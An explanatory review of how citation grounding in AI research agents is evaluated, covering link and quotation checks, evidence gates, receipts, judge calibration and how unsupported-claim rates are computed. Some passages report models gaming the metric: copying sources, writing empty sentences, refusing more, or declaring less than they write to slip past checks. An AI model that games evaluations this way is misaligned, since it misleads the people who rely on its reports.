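*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. Software checked whether each link opened. One judge then decided whether the page was on the claim's topic, and another decided whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows six of the models.

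| Model | Link opens | Topic fits | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the paper groups as frontier models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% to 77%. Checking whether links opened and pages were on topic also did little to identify the models whose claims were better supported. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both checks, but its pages supported far fewer of its claims.

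The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures support. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts to calibrate the judge, but do not report how often they agreed with it. The paper mentions 130 questions, but every model's success rate in the main comparison is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on only 30.

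In a second experiment, they changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so neither check would have detected the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up their contents. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The paper does not give the number of citations used to calculate each percentage, and the starting figures of 78.6% and 80.0% could come from samples as small as 14 and 5 citations.

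The topic judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the judge of facts, but if the same limit applied, some of the "unsupported" claims may have had support later on the page.

### Which sentences does a citation cover?

Before judging a citation, an evaluator needs an attribution rule to determine which sentences the citation is supposed to support. Suppose an answer reads: "The first trial enrolled 240 adults. In a second trial, nine patients fainted [B]." Source B covers only the second trial. The attribution rules in three recent studies would lead to different treatments of this answer.

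| Attribution rule | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| B covers all preceding uncited sentences in the passage (Onweller and colleagues) | Unsupported | Supported |
| B covers only the nearest preceding claim (Zhang and colleagues, on clinical questions) | No citation | Supported |
| A model decides which citations belong to each sentence (Hirsch and colleagues) | Probably no citation | Supported |

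The last rule comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The rule can take a passage's meaning into account, but the model applying it can make mistakes.

The rule used by Onweller and colleagues suits a paragraph that relies on one source throughout. In other paragraphs, it can penalise a model by applying a link to earlier sentences that no reader would think it covers. A narrower rule can miss citations meant to cover several claims. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of an answer, and Zhang and colleagues found a citation for only 49.6% of its claims. When they let each citation extend back over up to five claims, the share rose to 86.3%. For Claude Opus 5, which cites nearly every claim separately, the same change raised the share only from 98.0% to 98.3%.

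Evaluations also need a rule for scoring sentences with several citations. Onweller and colleagues scored a sentence against each of its sources separately, so a sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages would fail twice, even though the pages together support it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the judge all of a claim's quotations at once. If agents that search more also attach more sources to each sentence, separate scoring could explain part of the decline in scores as tool calls increase.

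### Do verbatim quotations support the claim?

A verbatim quotation should be easier to check than a link, because the reader does not have to search a whole page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues tested how often such quotations are sufficient. They used four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions about particular sections. Fourteen models then went through the same procedure:

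1. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and every model received the same ones.
2. The model wrote two or three short sentences. After each claim, it had to name a section and copy a short passage from it.
3. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
4. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the section named.
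5. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged how much of each claim its quotations supported.

The verbatim check in step 4 allowed small formatting differences. It also allowed a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the right order.

The table shows the claims of seven models at each of these stages. Each percentage is a share of all of that model's claims. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found sufficient quotations in the sections the model had read.

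| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
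| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Opus 5 copied its quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported fewer than four in ten of its claims. The verbatim check did not detect this problem, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same pass rate even though their support rates differed by a factor of two.

The rise to 85.1% after the search suggests that Opus 5's main fault was quoting too little of what it had read. In one answer, it recommended counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin and the risk but not the 12-week starting point.

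The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because, in the later search, DeepSeek V4 Flash both looked for passages and decided whether they supported the whole claim. Software confirmed that the passages were verbatim, but no person or second judge checked whether they were sufficient.

The last column does not give a fair comparison of Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini with the other models, because the search covered only claims that already had a verbatim quotation with partial support, and many claims from these two models had no such quotation. Haiku's 38.6% is therefore a minimum. A claim that fails the pointer check has a faulty citation but may still have support in the source.

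#### How the quotations fell short

The judge sorted the shortfalls into four types. The counts are for Opus 5.

| Type | What happens | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim includes something the quotation does not cover, such as the 12 weeks | 347 |
| Strength inflation | "May consider" becomes "should" | 40 |
| Scope inflation | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for everyone | 9 |
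| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | 5 |

The last number may be too low because the definitions let the judge call something a causal upgrade only if the quotation contained a word that signals an association. S2 has no such word, so the trial record's "lowers" would probably count as an unsupported addition rather than a causal upgrade.

Each sentence counted as one claim, however many facts it contained, so a longer sentence had more points to support. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but length explains only part of the gap between them. Among sentences of fewer than 25 words with a verbatim quotation, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

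The instructions also affected the results. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT" passage, which may have encouraged models to quote too little. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, Opus 5's full-support rate rose from the headline figure of 37.1% to 54.0%. Some of this change could be chance, because Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two other runs with the original prompt. Across all the models, quotations became about 27% longer on average.

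#### How reliable was the judge?

Two authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's labels. Their labels matched the judge's on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs (kappa of 0.858 and 0.810), about as well as they matched each other (0.853). In every disagreement with the judge, the judge's label was stricter. Of the 30 pairs that the judge labelled partly supported, the two authors labelled four or five fully supported. If the same proportion applied to Opus 5, its rate of full support would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37%.

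A different judge can also lower the rate. Among Opus 5's claims with a verbatim quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 37.8% as fully supported, GPT-5 mini 38.9% and Grok 4.3 29.6%. Grok 4.3 was stricter than DeepSeek V4 Flash on every model's claims, so these percentages are hard to interpret unless the report names the judge.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the fourteen models tested, but there is little sign that it favoured its own answers as a judge. It ranked itself seventh by the share of cited claims with full support, as did GPT-5 mini, while Grok 4.3 ranked it sixth. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash also chose the guideline sections that every model received and decided which sentences counted as claims, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that this affected its own results.

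The setting was favourable because the guidelines were supposed to contain an answer to every question. Models may quote less well when the evidence is thin. An exact quotation can also misrepresent its source if it starts or stops in the wrong place. For example, "the drug prevents strokes" is a verbatim quotation from a source that states "no trial has shown that the drug prevents strokes".

### Matching names and numbers

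Software can go beyond quotations and check whether the names and numbers in a claim occur in the evidence. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, did this for a system that recommends credit cards. One program calculates the best cards for a customer, and a language model then explains the result as a list of claims. Each claim has a sentence for the customer and separate fields in which the model declares the evidence identifiers, names and numbers it used. A claim has to pass four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

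1. Every declared evidence identifier exists.
2. Every declared name is on a list taken from the evidence.
3. Every declared number exactly matches an entry on a similar list.
4. The claim cites the right type of evidence. A claim that justifies a card's fee, for example, must cite the calculation of when that fee pays for itself.

The third gate compares numbers as text, so it rejects 2400.0 if the list contains 2400.00. Three raters checked 25 claims by hand and found four that the gates had rejected even though all their names and numbers were in the evidence. Differences in trailing zeros were the main reason. A program can avoid this error by converting both to numbers before comparing them.

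The raters also found the opposite error. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of names, but the gates passed it because the model had left its declaration fields empty and there was nothing to check. A model can therefore avoid the checks, even unintentionally, by declaring less than it writes. To prevent this, the software has to extract names and numbers from the sentence itself, which requires some of the claim extraction that the declared fields were meant to avoid.

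Numbers from 0 to 3 pass automatically, so the number gate would not catch a claim that a customer needs three cards when the program chose two. The gates can also accept a real fee attached to the wrong card, because they check each item separately.

The gates rejected 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o mini and 47.9% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta warns against reading these as hallucination rates, and the reasons for rejection support that warning. After Sonnet had one chance to correct its output, 841 claims still failed. All of them cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also had a number error.

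In a smaller run that recorded the citations, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the fourth gate cited evidence, but none of the required type. This resembles citing the eye study for a vaccine claim, except that the software had a rule for the type of source each claim needs. The rule may be too strict in places. In a separate check of 25 such rejections, most of the raters agreed with the gate on 22, but one rater accepted some of the other evidence as adequate. The check included only rejected claims, so it could not reveal claims that the gate had wrongly passed.

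### Does an intact record show support?

Some systems keep a tamper-evident record of where each claim came from. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, describe a receipt that links an agent's claim to a source passage and to the steps that the agent took. A program accepts the receipt if:

- the claim appears at the recorded place in the agent's output
- the cited passage exists in the version of the source that the agent read
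- the quotation and its position match the passage
- the log of the agent's steps is complete and in the original order.

The program relies partly on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text and which change if the text changes. In 1,280 tests, Hu and colleagues tampered with valid receipts, for instance by moving a receipt from one claim to another or substituting a different version of the source. The program detected 1,275 of these changes.

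The test of whether a valid receipt also indicates support used 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people labelled every pair, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows counts calculated from the published rates, which imply that the passage supported the claim in exactly half the pairs.

| What the check required | Supported pairs accepted, of 192 | Unsupported pairs accepted, of 192 |
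|---|---|---|
| A valid receipt | 190 | 180 |
| At least half the claim's words in the passage | 170 | 62 |
| The same, with matching numbers, names and times, and no opposites | 164 | 14 |
| Approval by an entailment model | 167 | 28 |
| Approval by a prompted judge | 170 | 23 |

The receipt check accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported pairs (94%). Some parts of the paper describe a verifier that also compares words, but this check did not include that comparison, because the word test on its own accepted only 62 unsupported pairs. The receipt check tested only whether the record was intact, so the result is expected and does not count against receipts as protection from tampering.

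A simple word-overlap rule accepted 62 unsupported pairs. Adding checks on numbers, names and times, one after another, reduced this to 47, 32 and then 22, and adding a list of opposites such as "before" and "after" reduced it to 14. Together, these rules accepted fewer unsupported pairs than the prompted judge, but also fewer supported ones. On types of error that had not been used to develop the rules, they accepted 9.4% of unsupported pairs, compared with 12.5% for the judge.

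The test pairs may have suited these rules, since many of the errors involved numbers, names, times or direct contradictions. The trial record has a different kind of error, which the rules would probably miss because none of them tests for cause. "The drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg" shares six of its eight countable words with S2, has the right number and contains none of the listed opposites.

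### Where do citation errors start?

A research agent often consists of several models that pass notes to each other. One searches, another summarises and a third, called the orchestrator, writes the report. A check on the final report can show that a citation is wrong, but not which model made the mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each model's sentences with the material that it received, and distinguish four errors:

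- The input does not support the sentence, which they call a hallucination.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence cites some of the sources it needs, but not all.

Only the first concerns the content of the sentence. In the other three, the sentence agrees with the model's input but readers cannot fully trace it to a source. The method assumes that each model's input is correct, so it does not count an error against an orchestrator that accurately repeats a mistake from its input.

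They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. A pointer check could find a sentence with no citation but would miss most of the hallucinations, because a hallucinated sentence can cite a real and relevant page.

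Models that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. In MS-Agent, another of the three systems, 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had an error, compared with 62.0% in AI-Q's search summaries, which combine all the pages found for a query. This is consistent with models confusing sources when they combine many pages, although the two systems also use different models.

Human labels matched the automatic method's categories for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q (kappa of 0.62), so the exact shares are uncertain. The diagnosis was still accurate enough to be useful. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it passages from the original pages instead of another model's notes. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, then rose by 5% with no loss in report quality.

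## How should the rate of unsupported claims be computed and reported?

Two evaluators can agree on every verdict and still publish very different unsupported-claim rates, because they can differ in what they count and what they divide by. Suppose a model fills in a record like the trial record for each of six drug trials. People have checked each claim against the passage it cites, so verifier error does not affect the rates.

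| Record | Finding | Population | Certainty | Schema-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 claims, all fully supported | Fully supported | Not addressed | Yes |
| 2 | 3 claims, all fully supported | Fully supported | No citation | Yes |
| 3 | 2 claims, both fully supported | Fully supported | Fully supported | Yes |
| 4 | 1 claim, partly supported | Cited source does not open | No citation | Yes |
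| 5 | 3 claims, 1 fully supported, 2 not addressed | Fully supported | Not addressed | No, a bracket is missing |
| 6 | Refusal, no claims | None | None | Yes, the schema permits a refusal |

The records contain 25 claims, of which 17 have full support. The other eight count as unsupported here, including the two without a citation and the one whose source does not open. The same verdicts give all of these rates:

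| Denominator | Calculation | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| All claims, averaged over responses | Mean of 12.5%, 20%, 0%, 100% and 60% | 38.5% |
| Filled fields, counting any with an unsupported claim | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Responses with claims, counting any with an unsupported claim | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| All requests, counted the same way | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Assessable claims only | 5 of 22 | 23% |
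| Assessable claims in schema-valid records only | 2 of 17 | 12% |

The rate per claim suits a developer whose software uses each claim separately. Someone who needs the whole record to be right is better served by the rate per response, which is the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim, but this rate depends heavily on how many claims each response contains. If 3% of claims are unsupported, independently of one another, a response with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Calculating a rate for each response and then averaging those rates, as FActScore does, gives the three claims in record 4 as much total weight as the eight in record 1.

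Reporting a separate rate for each field shows a developer which fields have the highest share of unsupported claims. In the six records, four of the five "certainty" claims are unsupported, compared with one of the five "population" claims and three of the 15 "finding" claims.

An "unsupported-claim rate" can have different denominators. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for answering questions from conflicting documents, uses the term for the share of answered questions with at least one unsupported claim. By that definition, the rate for the six records is 80%, not 32%.

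### The Knowledge Layer Model formulas

Ozturk and Aydiner propose four rates that make missing evidence visible among material claims, which are those that could affect a reader's interpretation or decision. A claim's "bound" evidence is the evidence the record attaches to it. In the formulas, N is the number of material claims, N₂ is the number with full support, N_A is the number whose bound evidence an evaluator can open and assess, and N_M is the number with no bound evidence.

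| Rate | Formula | Six records |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | N₂ ÷ N | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Assessment coverage | N_A ÷ N | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Missing binding | N_M ÷ N | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Conditional support | N₂ ÷ N_A | 17 of 22 (77%) |

Claim support equals assessment coverage multiplied by conditional support. A score can be low because evidence is missing or unreadable, which lowers coverage, or because the available evidence is inadequate, which lowers conditional support. Ozturk and Aydiner make claim support the main measure because a system cannot raise it by leaving out citations. They always report conditional support together with coverage. If no claim can be assessed, conditional support is "not estimable" rather than zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

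Ozturk and Aydiner propose these formulas but have not yet run the human evaluation they designed them for. The unsupported-claim rate equals one minus claim support only if claims without assessable evidence count as unsupported, as they do above. The six records contain three such claims. An evaluator who prefers to leave them undecided can report a range, here five to eight unsupported claims out of 25.

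### How can the rate improve without better support?

The rate of unsupported claims may fall because of a change in what the model writes or in what the evaluator counts. Each such change can be detected from another figure reported alongside the rate.

| Change | Companion figure |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer claims | Supported claims per response |
| The model refuses more often | Share of requests answered |
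| The model makes vaguer claims | Share of claims that need no evidence beyond the question |
| The model copies its source | Share of copied text, and the rate among sentences it wrote itself |
| The model adds true but irrelevant claims | Share of claims relevant to the question |
| The model leaves out evidence | Assessment coverage and missing binding |
| The evaluator drops invalid outputs | Validity rate, and the unsupported-claim rate in invalid outputs |

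*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these changes after Qwen3.5-9B was rewarded for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model or for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. A sentence is "empty" if a checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

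| Measure | No training | Reward only | With drift penalty | With copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Copied text | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Match with reference answers | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

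All three kinds of training raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers match the references less often. The penalties mostly replaced one shortcut with another. This is an extreme case because the training optimised the rate directly, but a developer who keeps whichever prompt scores best also optimises it, though less strongly.

Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to supported sentences that were neither copied nor empty. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The number of such sentences is therefore useful to report alongside the error rate, even for an evaluator who does no training.

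A model's measured precision can depend heavily on how evaluators score responses without claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested FAITH, a training method that taught a model to give very short answers. On general instructions, the model averaged 0.1 claims per response. Its precision was 10.1% when responses without claims scored zero and 78.1% when the evaluators excluded them. The ratio of these figures implies that only about 13% of its responses made any claim.

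Refusals may also explain much of a result from Nie and colleagues. EvoTrustRAG had an unsupported-claim rate of 7.1%, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary system, but it answered only 82.7% of questions, while the ordinary system answered all of them. If both figures cover the same questions, EvoTrustRAG gave an answer with an unsupported claim to 5.9% of all questions, 12.7 percentage points less than the ordinary system. Because EvoTrustRAG declined 17.3% of questions, the whole improvement could come from declining questions that the ordinary system answered with unsupported claims.

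Claim counts can also mislead, because a model can raise them by adding easy claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported claims. But the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the added facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain in precision (23.1 points) and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

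Relevance is hard to judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for models that wrote long answers. But where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the removals, so the real drop is probably smaller.

A companion figure also becomes less informative once it is a target. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained for accuracy gave brief, evasive answers. When the models were rewarded for making as many claims as the original model, the detail returned but accuracy fell. Results from Gupta's credit-card system also showed that the share of claims passing its checks can change independently of the number passing.

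### Why not combine validity and support in one score?

Some benchmarks set the content score of an invalid record to zero, as Singh and colleagues did. If every record has the same number of claims, the result is:

combined score = share of records that are valid × share of claims in valid records that have support

A model could then score 60% because all its records are valid but only 60% of their claims are supported, or because only 60% of its records are valid but every claim in those records is supported. Constrained decoding may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires better content.

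The score can rise while the output that reaches other software gets worse. Suppose 70% of a model's records are valid and 80% of the claims in them are supported, which gives a combined score of 56%. The developer then turns on constrained decoding, which makes every record valid. If only 40% of the claims in the newly valid records are supported, average support falls to 68%, and the combined score rises to the same figure. The share of unsupported claims among those passed to other software has increased from 20% to 32%.

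Averaging validity and support has the same problem, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Scoring a malformed record's support as zero is also wrong. Record 5 is missing a bracket, but two of its five claims have full support. If damage makes a record's claims unreadable, their support is unknown. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of models given misleading context, similarly treats a rate with a denominator of zero as undefined.

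A format rule can dominate a score that combines several measures. The FactGRPO training reward, for example, combines terms for precision, detail and relevance, but gives −1 to any response with malformed reasoning. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used this reward to score the outputs of several competing methods. FactGRPO's own outputs ranked highest, but only because every other method failed the format check.

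### Correcting for the judge's errors

The calculations so far assume correct verdicts. With a judge in place of people, the share of claims it accepts differs from the share that have support. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. It uses four quantities:

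- θ is the true share of claims with full support.
- p is the share of claims the judge accepts.
- q₁ is the share of supported claims the judge accepts, known as its sensitivity.
- q₀ is the share of unsupported claims the judge rejects, known as its specificity.

The accepted claims consist of supported claims that the judge rightly accepts and unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

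Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 92% of all claims. A labelled sample shows that it accepts 98% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones. The corrected share of supported claims is:

(0.92 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 89.7%

About 10.3% of claims are therefore unsupported, although the judge rejected only 8%. Out of 1,000 claims, it rejected about 62 of the 103 unsupported ones, missed the other 41, and wrongly rejected 18 supported ones.

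The corrected estimate is sensitive to q₀. If the judge rejects only 50% of unsupported claims, the corrected share of supported claims is 0.42 ÷ 0.48 = 87.5%, so 12.5% are unsupported. A ten-point change in q₀ moves the estimate by more than two points, even though the model's output and the judge's verdicts are the same.

A raw rate can also be too high. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared a verifier's labels with human labels on 6,921 claims. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims as unsupported (37%), but people had marked only 1,206 (17%), and 1,035 of the verifier's flags were correct. Whether the raw rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate as well as the judge. In the worked case, the raw rate is too low if the true rate is above about 4.8% and too high if it is below.

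Some evaluators label only the claims that a verifier accepted. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a blind expert review of 100 accepted claims found five errors, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. The sample included a separate group of claims that a second judge had disputed, so the researchers weighted the results. They estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274, were wrong. An audit like this measures errors among accepted claims, but estimating the overall rate also requires a similar sample of rejected claims.

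### When does the correction fail?

The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts unsupported claims as often as supported ones has a J of 0. The correction therefore multiplies any error in p by 1 ÷ J. In the worked case J is 0.58, so a one-point error in p becomes 1.7 points, whereas with a J of 0.1 it would become 10 points.

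The formula is undefined when J = 0. This happens, for example, when a judge accepts every claim, which gives a rate of 0% whatever the model wrote. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, concludes that without human labels, a judge's rate of 0% does not limit what the true rate could be. It also warns that the judge's error rates must use the same unit as the rate being corrected. For instance, a q₀ measured on whole responses cannot correct a rate per claim.

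A small labelled sample can make the corrected rate imprecise, especially because unsupported claims are often rare. In the worked case, 200 randomly chosen claims would include only about 20 unsupported ones. If the judge rejects 12 of those 20, the estimate of q₀ is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The corrected unsupported-claim rate could then range from about 8% to 16%, even if q₁ is exactly right. Chance can also produce an impossible result. If the judge had accepted 99% of all claims, the formula would give a supported share of 101.7%. Evaluators normally cap such values at 100%.

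If the evaluator labels extra claims that the judge rejected in order to find more unsupported ones, the estimate of q₀ will be too high unless the evaluator weights the sample to correct for this selection.

#### One calibration for several models

Human labels are expensive, and measuring q₀ and q₁ once and reusing them saves money. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different share of supported claims from the main data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those error rates can differ when the claims come from different models.

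Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported for both model A and model B. The judge accepts 98% of supported claims from either model, but it rejects 60% of A's unsupported claims and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. It therefore rejects 7.8% of A's claims and 5.8% of B's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on A gives unsupported-claim rates of 10.0% for A and 6.6% for B, which widens a false gap from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points.

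Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this kind of error reversed a comparison. Judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

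| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration made the raw result worse and put Gemma far behind. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, a different correction, correctly showed which model was ahead but overstated its lead.

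Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before using the same calibration for them. This check detects the problem in the biology case, but it can miss such problems elsewhere. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

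### How many human labels are enough?

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average difference between the judge and people without estimating q₀ and q₁. In its simplest form:

corrected share = p + (share people accept in the labelled sample − share the judge accepts there)

For example, if people accept 179 of 200 randomly chosen claims and the judge accepts 184, the correction is −2.5 points, and a raw rate of 92% becomes 89.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for the same labels. But the labelled claims have to be representative of the output under test, so testing a new model requires new labels.

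An evaluator could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Applying the published variance formulas to the worked case gives this comparison, which assumes that claims are independent and that the judged claims are numerous enough for their sampling error to be negligible.

| Method | 95% margin with 200 labels | Labels for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | About 400 |
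| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.9 points | About 540 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points | About 250 |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. The correction is still useful if suitable labels already exist and the share of supported claims has changed since those labels were made.

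Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points. This is a poor general guide because the corrected estimate is exactly zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, and the accompanying software reports no statistics with fewer. Fifteen is far too few to aim for, since a random sample of that size would include only one or two unsupported claims in the worked case. Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the worked case just passes at 0.42, but if it rejected 50% of unsupported claims instead of 60%, its squared correlation would fall to 0.34.

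An unsupported-claim rate measured by a judge still needs correcting when the judge's agreement with people is high. In the worked case, the judge agrees with people on 94% of claims, yet the rate it gives is more than a fifth below the true rate.

### Claims from one response are not independent

A response based on a misread source may contain several unsupported claims, and an easy question may produce none. Twenty claims from one response therefore give less information about a model than one claim from each of twenty responses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the loss:

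design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent claims. With 2,000 claims, 20 in each response, and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 2,000 claims are therefore equivalent to about 690 independent ones, and the correct interval is 1.7 times as wide as the one the usual formula gives.

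*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports a larger loss of effective sample size. It used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

A cluster bootstrap gives suitable intervals without a formula for the correlation. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses it for questions that share a chart, and the same steps work for claims that share a response:

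1. Draw responses at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every claim from each response drawn, and calculate the unsupported-claim rate.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

If several responses share a source document, the evaluator should resample whole documents rather than individual responses. For a corrected rate, each repetition must also redraw the labelled sample, recalculate the judge's error rates and reapply the correction. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁, which may be the largest part of the total uncertainty.

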